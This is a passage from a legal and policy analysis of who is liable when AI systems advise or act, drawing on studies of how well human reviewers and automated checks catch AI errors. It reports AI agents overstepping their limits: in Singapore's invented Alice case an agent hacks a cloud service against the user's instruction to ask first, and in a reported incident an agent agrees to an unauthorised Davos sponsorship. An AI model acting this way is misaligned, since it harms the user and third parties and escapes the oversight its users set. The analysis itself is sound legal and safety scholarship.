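Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Lummis did not seek re-election and will leave the Senate that month, so the bill's supporters will need a new sponsor.

### When the human only appears to decide

Some courts have refused to accept that a human made the decision just because a human had the last word. The Court of Justice of the European Union did so in December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender turned down an applicant with a poor score, and SCHUFA then declined to explain in detail how it had calculated the score. It argued that it had only supplied information and the lender had made the decision.

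EU data protection law generally gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The court held that producing a credit score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led lenders to refuse consumer loans almost every time. If only the refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant would have had no way to get the score explained, because the lender could not explain it and the agency would not have had to.

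*SCHUFA* concerns data rights and does not settle who must pay for a loss. It also leaves open how often a lender must depart from the scores before the decision counts as its own, though overruling one score in a thousand is presumably not enough.

An American judge found a similar gap in a case about recruitment. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through software that Workday supplies to employers, and was rejected every time. He sent one application at 12.55 in the morning and was rejected within the hour. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), allowed him to sue Workday for discrimination. Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as he alleged, they had delegated the task of rejecting applicants to its software.

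At the hearing, Judge Rita Lin had asked about a vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer who knew nothing about this could not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be. Lin also rejected any distinction between delegating a task to a person and delegating it to a program, because the earlier cases had depended on which function the employer delegated.

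Her order assumed that Mobley's allegations were true. Workday denies them and maintains that its tools make no hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In June 2026 Lin let most of the latest version of the lawsuit continue, including claims under California law by people who live and applied for jobs elsewhere. Workday had argued that it could not be liable under that law if its customer was not. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that Lin disagreed because an employer's agent can be liable for its own discriminatory conduct.

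The parties now dispute whether the applicants can sue together. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed a collective claim for age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up that group and to refuse to certify further nationwide classes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

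Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined the case. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak because most applications for popular jobs end in rejection or silence, and a tool could make those outcomes more likely for older applicants without adding a new one. The point about recruiters is stronger because each employer configures the features for itself, so recruiters may make the actual decision at some companies and only nominally make it at others.

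These rulings apply discrimination and data protection statutes and do not change the law of negligence. But their reasoning would help the patient if her doctor had approved the whole afternoon's list with one click. He would have been relying on the software completely, though the developer might claim that the suggestion about naproxen made no difference to a doctor who read nothing. If the software had spotted the letter, her name would not have been on the list.

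### Dividing the blame

If the developer and the doctor were both careless, a court can hold both liable. Suppose the patient's losses are $300,000, and a jury assigns 50% of the blame to the doctor, 30% to the developer and 20% to the clinic. Under the traditional rule, called joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays can seek contributions from the others. Many American states have restricted this rule. Where they have abolished it, the developer owes only its 30% share, or $90,000, and the patient bears the loss if the doctor can't pay his.

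The reviewer's carelessness therefore usually reduces what the developer finally pays but does not eliminate it. In *Benavides v Tesla*, for example, a Florida jury assigned a third of the blame to the carmaker and the rest to an inattentive driver. Most courts would also reduce the patient's damages if the clinic's software had asked whether she was taking anything new and she had carelessly answered no.

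Juries need evidence to choose the percentages, and AI systems can supply more of it than most witnesses. Yao proposes using the log of an interaction to find where things went wrong. The clinic's log might show that the doctor had four seconds for each renewal, that he never opened the letter, or that he opened it and the software displayed the wrong page. If the clinic had set his workload, the four seconds would count against the clinic as well as the doctor.

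A California statute, AB 316, now bars developers from blaming the AI itself, but they can still argue about such facts, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). A developer can't argue that the software chose to renew the naproxen, but it can still argue that the doctor should have noticed.

### With nobody in between

When the clinic lets the software send renewals itself, the developer no longer has a doctor to warn or to share the damages as a co-defendant. It would probably also lose the protection of a law like the RISE Act, which depends on a professional using the system. The doctor gives up control over the prescription but no longer risks having to pay damages for missing an error in a four-second review.

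The patient loses a defendant who was probably insured, and her claim against the clinic may also become harder to win. An employer is normally liable for an employee's carelessness at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Software is not an employee, so this rule does not make the clinic liable for the software's mistakes.

In one respect, European law protects people better when no human takes part in a decision about them. If a computer alone rejects a loan application, the applicant can usually demand that a person reconsider the decision. An applicant whose file a bank employee has genuinely considered has no such right under the same rule, even if the employee made the same mistake as the computer.

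## How many errors human reviewers catch

Requiring a doctor's signature protects the patient with arthritis only if doctors refuse a large share of the wrong renewals they see. Researchers measure this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow the wrong advice. In recent experiments, reviewers stopped from about one in seven errors to three in five, and usually fewer than half.

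### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias leads people to follow a wrong suggestion despite evidence against it, and to overlook a problem because the software gave no warning. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, calls the first a commission error and the second an omission error. The doctor who renews the naproxen makes both, because the software recommended the drug and displayed no warning about the apixaban.

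According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research from aviation, medicine and the military traced people's failure to catch errors in automated work to how they divide their attention. A doctor with forty prescription renewals to review and a full waiting room has to give something less attention, and a task that a machine already seems to be handling is an easy choice.

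Time pressure makes this worse. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools for *Looks Fine to Me*, and one admitted to being "more mindless" when rushing. Another had checked the system's work at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. That habit is understandable. If the clinic's software is right 199 times out of 200, a doctor who checks its work will almost always find nothing wrong, and can almost always get away with not checking.

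Reviewers also often lack independent information. The physicians in Utah, for example, relied on what the system had gathered. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to a system as its output becomes harder to verify.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the design of the best-known experiment, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.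 Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

The AI product did not exist, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to opinions they believe come from an AI. Few hospitals would keep a real product that was wrong 30% of the time.

Physicians did better in an experiment with a working system. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that looks up guidelines and textbooks and cites passages from them. They could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases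 (64.6%).

That figure is higher than the catch rate because it leaves out the questions that the physician and CORA both got wrong. A reviewer who doesn't know the answer has little chance of correcting a system's error. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and that the physician finished with the right answer in only those 31, about a third.

Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited passages supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations experimentally. Still, a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. If the clinic's screen showed last year's note approving naproxen beside the suggestion, the doctor might feel less need to look for a newer letter.

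Training does not seem to solve the problem. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. The researchers inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for a randomly chosen group. About 70% of the physicians consulted it, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower.

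Explanations have not helped much either. In an earlier randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who saw systematically biased AI predictions were right 61.7% of the time, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Adding explanations raised this to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

An AI system that seldom errs can do little harm even if its reviewers are mediocre and trust it too much. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings by pathologists, and adopting a wrong prediction did harm in 12. This result does not show that the pathologists were excellent reviewers, since some of them would have misread the other slides without help.

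### Approving an agent's actions

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

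A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers approve requests without reading them, because most requests are harmless. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and five are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 995 (99.5%), and a reviewer who reads nothing approves all 1,000. To tell the two apart, one has to know which requests were dangerous.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they evidently read some of them. But a user may reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way, so this figure doesn't measure how many errors users catch either.

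Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Differences between testers may explain some of that decline, since people who click without reading might reach 50 requests sooner.

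The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace manual approval with an automated check as the default for many customers. Even so, if real users catch three times as many such commands as these testers did, they would still miss more than half.

People without a software background did better when the requests were easier to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for what the user had asked, and seven went beyond it. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

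Whether the other 40% were mistakes depends on what counts as an error. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few people would mind. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. The participants may have been sensibly judging harm, while Yan measured whether the agent kept to its instructions.

Yan had another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The share of excessive actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. They chose "ask me" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent did ask, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions, so postponing a decision to an approval step may not improve it.

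People change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

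That is plausible for code, which a programmer can often restore, but less reassuring for a payment or a prescription, where an interruption may come too late. A rise in interruptions also does not necessarily mean that users are catching dangerous actions more often. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

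Reviewers catch errors best when the errors are visible. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes code that failed a check, and sometimes code with a defect that the checks missed. Participants readily noticed the failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect and misread it. The naproxen renewal is a hidden defect because the form looks the same as a correct one.

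### Which catch rate a clinic could assume

None of these experiments involved repeat prescriptions, and the tasks differ too much for an average to mean anything:

| Task | How often the machine was wrong | Share of its errors that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Rating mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | 30%, after ten correct suggestions | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
| Answering dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 12.5% | 34% |
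| Approving an agent's everyday actions (Yan) | 39% | 60% |
| Approving a coding agent's commands (Anthropic) | One planted command per session | 14% |

A reasonable starting assumption is that a doctor reviewing advice that takes expertise to judge will catch between a fifth and a half of the errors. The assumed rate should be lower for someone clicking through routine requests. The 60% figure is for actions that an ordinary person can recognise as excessive from a plain description, so it doesn't apply to errors like a missed drug interaction.

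The rate in a clinic could be above or below this range. The machines in the first three experiments were wrong far more often than a clinic would tolerate, which gave people more reason to stay alert. The experiments were also short, and participants had no patients waiting. On the other hand, a real doctor may know the patient, can phone a colleague and is accountable for the result, while Chanda and colleagues told their physicians not to consult anyone or anything else.

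A clinic that removes the doctor because it assumes doctors catch no errors would need its own measurements to support that assumption, as would a developer that assumes doctors catch most errors. The smaller the share of errors doctors actually catch, the less the software has to improve before it can safely work alone.

### Rejecting correct advice

A reviewer can also make things worse by overruling a machine that was right. In the dermatology experiment, physicians who had answered wrongly adopted CORA's correct answer in 110 of 171 cases and did not adopt it in the other 61. Physicians switched from a right answer to CORA's wrong one only 17 times. In the clinic, a doctor who overrules the machine when it is right refuses a renewal that the patient needs.

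Both mistakes affect how well people and AI systems perform together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. In decision tasks, where a person usually chose after seeing the AI's advice, that loss was 0.27 standard deviations.

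People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same procedure for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

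If so, a doctor adds most where he knows more than the software, such as when he remembers the patient's hospital stay. Where the software is generally better, his corrections may do more harm than good. However, these experiments mostly measured accuracy or overall quality, and such scores can count a needless refusal the same as a fatal bleed. A doctor who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if the errors he stops are the dangerous ones.

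The experiments in the analysis appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so most used much weaker AI systems than doctors have now. Later trials have not reversed the finding. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

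### Whether requiring review makes things worse

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on governments' use of algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to overrule the algorithm, and some call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green objects that all of them are based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Police in London, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant, and are frequently harsher to Black defendants than to white ones with the same risk score.

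The rules also make officials feel safe buying a flawed system they would otherwise hesitate to buy, because a person makes the final decision. When the system goes wrong, that person gets the blame, despite having had little say in the purchase or in how much time there was to check the system. The doctor with four seconds for each renewal is in this position. Green would make agencies publish evidence that a system is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and would bar them from using the system until the public had reviewed and approved their case for it.

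One reply is that most experiments give people no chance to learn to review well. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis. The typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice. Only ten of the papers included feedback on which answers had been right. When people received explanations without feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations, but with explanations and feedback they did better by 0.30.

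This evidence is encouraging but not yet strong. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 results and is compatible with no benefit. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the studies may explain the gap, since no study in the set compared the same task with and without feedback. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors, so review can work outside the laboratory.

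A second reply is to let software do the tedious part of the checking. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had planted for the testers. The testers refused only six commands that the check would have allowed, so using both would have stopped hardly any more than the check alone. But the planted commands were designed to be clearly dangerous. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, the check missed 17%. Anthropic conceded that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

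These replies show that better review may be possible, but they do not justify a rule that only requires a person to sign. A clinic could comply without giving its doctors feedback, time or a second check. Doctors rarely find out whether a renewal they signed caused a bleed, so they will not learn from ordinary work which suggestions to distrust.

The clinic could supply the missing feedback by planting wrong renewals among the real ones. If a doctor signed a planted renewal, the clinic would block it and tell the doctor immediately. The clinic would also learn how often its doctors catch such errors. If they stopped 30 of 100 planted errors, the clinic could be reasonably confident that the true rate for errors of that sort was between about 20% and 40%.

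## What the law of negligence and products asks once the system acts

A clinic that knows how many wrong prescription renewals its doctors stop can estimate how much harm it would cause by taking the doctors out of the process. That estimate matters in negligence law because reasonable care means taking more precautions when the danger is greater.

### The Hand formula

The American judge Learned Hand expressed this idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sunk while its attendant was ashore, where he had been since the previous day. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if one happened (L) and the burden of preventing it (B). Leaving out a precaution is careless if B is less than P times L.

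Suppose the clinic's software handles 20,000 renewals a year and gets one in 200 wrong. One in 100 of the wrong renewals that reach a patient causes a serious bleed, at a cost of $300,000. With so many patients, P becomes the number of bleeds the clinic should expect in a year. If doctors catch 40% of the errors, removing them has this effect:

| | Doctor reviews each renewal | Software sends renewals itself |
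|---|---|---|
| Wrong renewals a year | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong renewals that reach patients | 60 | 100 |
| Expected bleeds a year (P) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Expected loss (P × L) | $180,000 | $300,000 |
| Loss avoided by halving the software's errors | $90,000 | $150,000 |

Suppose an upgrade that reads scanned hospital letters would halve the errors and cost $120,000 a year. Because it would prevent only half the bleeds, the clinic should compare its cost with the last row. The clinic can reasonably do without the upgrade while the doctor is there, but leaving it out becomes careless once the doctor has gone, even though the software and the legal standard are the same.

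The doctor's review is also a precaution. At 30 seconds a renewal, it takes about 167 hours a year, which costs $25,000 at $150 an hour, and it prevents $120,000 of expected loss. On these figures, removing the doctor without an equally good replacement would be careless. But if doctors catch only 5% of the errors, their review prevents $15,000 of expected loss, less than it costs. A clinic could measure how many errors its doctors catch by planting wrong renewals among the real ones.

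Courts rarely do this arithmetic. Hand conceded two years later that attempts to put numbers on his terms were illusory, and useful at most for showing which factor mattered. English judges weigh the same factors without a formula. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), the House of Lords held that an employer should have given goggles to a mechanic who was already blind in one eye, because a splinter could cost him all his sight. The employer owed him this even if it did not have to give goggles to his colleagues.

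A firm also cannot defend itself just by showing that it did what everyone else does. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If most clinics stopped reviewing renewals, that would be evidence of what is reasonable, but not conclusive evidence.

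### What each party could have done

The formula does not identify who should have taken the precaution. A working group of more than 20 Singaporean lawyers, academics and industry representatives tried to answer that question for AI agents in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), published by the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The paper starts from what each party controls and tests its answers on an invented case.

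Alice uses a general-purpose assistant from Company Y. She tells it to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact step, then asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Her details are in a document on a cloud service that is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks the service. The break-in prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents, and thieves use some of them for identity fraud. The agent's written reasoning shows that it classed the break-in as high-impact but went ahead without asking because Alice was asleep and the class might fill up.

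The group thought that the developer of the underlying model could reasonably have trained it to follow instructions, built safeguards against illegal acts and disclosed the gaps in them. Company Y could have tested how the finished agent behaved and given Alice ways to supervise it. With the precautions that Yao proposes for agents, and some that follow from the clinic's case, the possible failures look like this:

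| | Careless developer | Careless deployer | Careless user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Never checks whether the agent obeys instructions or takes illegal short cuts | Puts it to work on a task that nobody tested | Keeps relying on it after errors appear |
| Permissions | Gives it wide access by default | Connects it to records the task doesn't need | Hands over passwords the task doesn't need |
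| Spending | Lets it pay or sign without a limit | Sets the limit far above normal purchases | Grants it blanket authority to buy |
| Monitoring | Keeps no usable log | Assigns nobody to read the warnings | Ignores alerts meant for the user |
| Stopping and undoing | Builds no approval step before irreversible acts | Has no way to recall an order | Lets an obvious mistake continue |

Users should be held to the least demanding standard. Some members of the group suggested judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user", and the group doubted that she should have to watch the agent constantly, since people use such agents to avoid doing the work themselves. She had already done more than most people by telling it to ask first. A patient in Utah who renews a prescription through a chatbot can do even less. She can answer its questions honestly, but she can't test it or change what it has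 access to.

How much to expect of a model's developer is less clear. Some members would have limited its duties to general risks, because it can't foresee every use of the model, while others replied that it has the most control over how the model behaves. English law may lean towards the first view. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), careless users and developers of narrow applications are more likely to be liable than developers of general-purpose models that someone else put to an untested use. A developer whose software only renews prescriptions would therefore find it hard to argue that it did not expect anyone to rely on it for that purpose.

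The agent's own explanation of what went wrong is weak evidence. IMDA warns that the reasoning an agent writes down may not accurately describe what led to its action. Records of which tools it used and which approvals it received are more dependable, if someone kept them. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a firm that controlled the logging and kept poor records.

The group accepted that the agent in Alice's case might have broken in even if everyone had taken reasonable care. A negligence claim would then fail, and the victims would bear their own losses unless they could recover under some other rule. Strict liability is one of several proposals to replace or supplement negligence, and some members would apply it to such cases.

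### Harm that nobody quite foresaw

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. The statement is not binding, but it may be influential because few English courts have considered these questions. The UKJT finds that existing English law can deal with most harm from AI. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, it also concludes that a developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable for what a system does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Liability would depend largely on how autonomous the system was and how closely someone should have supervised it.

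The taskforce is more lenient when a human misuses the system. It compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some buyers will stab people. The manufacturer is not normally liable when one does, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. An AI system's "decision" does not break the chain. If it did, firms could reduce their liability by supervising their systems less.

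Liability then depends on how precisely a firm must have foreseen the harm. The usual test is whether it should have foreseen the type of harm, not the exact way it came about. The House of Lords applied this rule in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Workmen had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. He could recover damages because burns were foreseeable, even though nobody could have expected an explosion.

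IMDA gives a similar example of a company that deploys a trading agent. The company may not foresee that the agent will steal from other people's accounts, but it should foresee that the agent might cause financial loss. On that view, a company often cannot defend itself by showing that its agent behaved surprisingly. Members of the group disagreed about whether to go further. Some argued that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so everyone who builds or uses one accepts the risk. But "something unexpected may happen" does not identify a type of harm, and if it were enough, almost any harm would be foreseeable.

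The clinic's case is much easier than Alice's. A wrong renewal that injures a patient is an obvious risk of software that sends renewals, however strange the mistake in the code. It is harder to argue that a company selling a booking assistant should have expected a break-in at a cloud server. But each published incident, including those in which agents deleted companies' data, makes that argument easier.

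Causation can be harder to prove than foreseeability, because it may be impossible to establish what a better-tested version of an opaque system would have done. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) reports that the UKJT thinks courts might approach causation differently as a result. But causation can sometimes be proved without knowing how the software reasoned. If the clinic had held back every renewal with an unread hospital letter, the naproxen would not have gone out.

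California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from blaming harm on the system's autonomy. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the statute is narrow. It does not create strict liability, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else's carelessness.

A developer may therefore use much the same evidence as before to make a different argument. In California, it cannot defend itself by saying that the agent decided by itself to hack the server, but it can argue that no reasonable developer would have expected an agent to do so. The claimant can respond to the second argument by asking what the developer tested and which earlier incidents it knew about. This helps claimants, although courts might well have rejected the first argument anyway, as the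 Canadian tribunal did when Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot.

### An employee, a contractor or a tool

People have delegated tasks to one another for centuries, and agency law determines who answers for the results. In this body of law an "agent" is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. Three of its rules look useful for software:

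- An employer controls how employees do their work, and is liable for the harm they carelessly cause while doing it.
- A client who hires an independent contractor chooses the result but not the method, and is generally not liable for the contractor's carelessness.
- An employer is usually not liable for an employee who abandons the job for purposes of his own, which American lawyers call a frolic.

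Yao applies the rules on independent contractors and frolics to AI agents. A user who asks for a flight or a speaking slot sets the goal and leaves the method to the agent, like someone who hires a contractor, so the user should not automatically be liable for the method. If the agent abandons the user's goal entirely, it is on a frolic, and Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

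These rules move liability between two people, and software isn't a person. A client can escape liability for a careless contractor partly because the victim can sue the contractor, who may be insured. An employee on a frolic is personally liable for what he does. When an AI agent takes the contractor's place, relieving the user of liability leaves no defendant, and the rule does not explain why the developer should become one. Yao has to rely on product liability to reach the developer. An AI agent also doesn't have purposes of its own in the way an employee visiting a friend on company time does, so what looks like a frolic may be a poor attempt at the assigned task.

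Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, add that agency law is based on one principal controlling one agent, whereas the company that trains a model, the company that builds the product around it and the user who writes the instructions all influence what an AI agent does. The threat of damages also makes a human agent more careful, but software has no money or reputation to lose. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which summarizes American agency law, more simply treats a computer program as a tool of its user, even when the program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated.

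That works for a calculator, but it is harsher on Alice, who can't inspect the tool and told it not to do what it did. The Singapore group considered agency law briefly and then concentrated on contract and negligence. According to Solicitors Journal, the UKJT also found it difficult to extend an employer's liability for employees to cover an AI system itself, though an employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. Workday's possible liability as an employer's agent does not raise this problem, because Workday is a company.

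A different rule could help the patient with arthritis. English hospitals owe their patients some duties that they can't pass on. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the UKJT's view that an NHS trust could be liable for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool even if the trust had taken all reasonable steps. The trust could then seek a contribution from the tool's developer. If English courts treated a clinic's prescribing the same way, the patient would still have someone to sue after the doctor was removed. The rule protects patients because of their relationship with the hospital, so it would not help strangers who suffered a loss because of the hospital's software.

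### The sponsorship at Davos

Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny technology company in San Francisco, asked his agent only for a speaking slot or meetings, but overnight it agreed to the Davos sponsorship with a Swiss businessman, according to a New York Times story reprinted as The Star's *AI agents* (2026). Yao recounts that the organisers threatened to bar Heyneman when he said he could not pay the 24,000 francs (about $31,000), and that he paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. These facts come from a newspaper and not from a court judgment, so the legal analysis has to be tentative.

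A court would first ask whether Heyneman owed the 24,000 francs at all, and only then whether anyone had been careless. If a human assistant had made the deal, it would bind him provided he had authorised her to spend that much or had led the businessman to believe he had. Asking for a speaking slot does not obviously authorise a sponsorship. But Heyneman had let the agent write to people on his behalf, and a court might think this made its authority look wider than it was. If the court treated the agent as a tool, it would instead ask what a reasonable recipient would have taken Heyneman's messages to mean, and he would be more likely to lose.

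He might also argue that the businessman knew the offer was a mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal considered mistakes by software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led two trading programs to deal at about 250 times the market price. The majority upheld the trades. It considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, and found that he knew of no mistake. A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader who learned of the price would have recognised it as an error. IMDA doubts that the majority's approach suits AI agents, which make choices that no programmer considered. Heyneman's case is simpler in one respect, because the other party was human and a court could ask what the businessman knew. Davos sponsorships are expensive, so he would not have known from the price alone that the offer was a mistake.

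If the contract was binding, or if Heyneman paid a reasonable sum to settle the dispute, he could try to recover the money from the firm that supplied the agent. Yao thinks the firm may be at fault if it let the agent negotiate and commit money without a spending cap or an approval step. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts, his own carelessness would reduce his claim.

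The Hand formula favours him. If one in 1,000 of the agent's commitments of this size is unauthorised, an approval step before each one prevents an expected loss of up to $31 and takes the user about a minute. For a $10 purchase the same calculation gives one cent, so a sensible limit would let small purchases through and stop large ones. Users approve many requests without thinking, but people tend to notice a request to spend 24,000 francs, and this one would have waited until he woke up. The main drawback of the approval step is that an opportunity may disappear overnight, and few people would pay $31,000 to avoid that risk.

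Heyneman would need to show more than carelessness by the firm. Because he lost only money, he would also need a contract or an assumption of responsibility by the firm, and the contract may make users responsible for whatever the agent does. Laws against unfair terms may help a consumer more than a founder acting for his business. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by an AI agent. Even if the firm were liable, a court would have to decide how much Heyneman lost, because his 4,000 euros got him into the event.

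### Defective software

An injured person can sometimes sue over a defect in the product instead of the maker's conduct. American courts distinguish a manufacturing defect, where one item departs from the intended design, from a design defect, where the design makes every item dangerous. A manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing defect even if it took every possible care. For a design defect, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which brings back much of the Hand formula.

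The patient with arthritis could propose an alternative design that is cheap and easy to explain, in which the software holds a renewal for a doctor whenever the record contains a letter it could not read. Only the developer of the advising version could answer that a doctor would have seen every renewal anyway.

Herbosch suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would spare claimants the argument about alternative designs. This fits a case where the developer meant to include hospital letters but half of them were missing or mislabelled. It fits less well when the developer planned to use too little data in the first place. As IMDA notes, no fixed number of examples makes a model properly trained, so a court would have to decide what was adequate, which is again a question about reasonable design.

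US law has not fully settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died after using a companion chatbot sued its developer. A federal judge in Florida allowed several claims to proceed, including some about the app's design, without deciding whether they were true. The judge treated the app as a product so far as the claims concerned defects in it rather than the ideas expressed in it. Someone injured by a system that acts can base a claim on what the software did, and needs to rely much less on the ideas it expressed.

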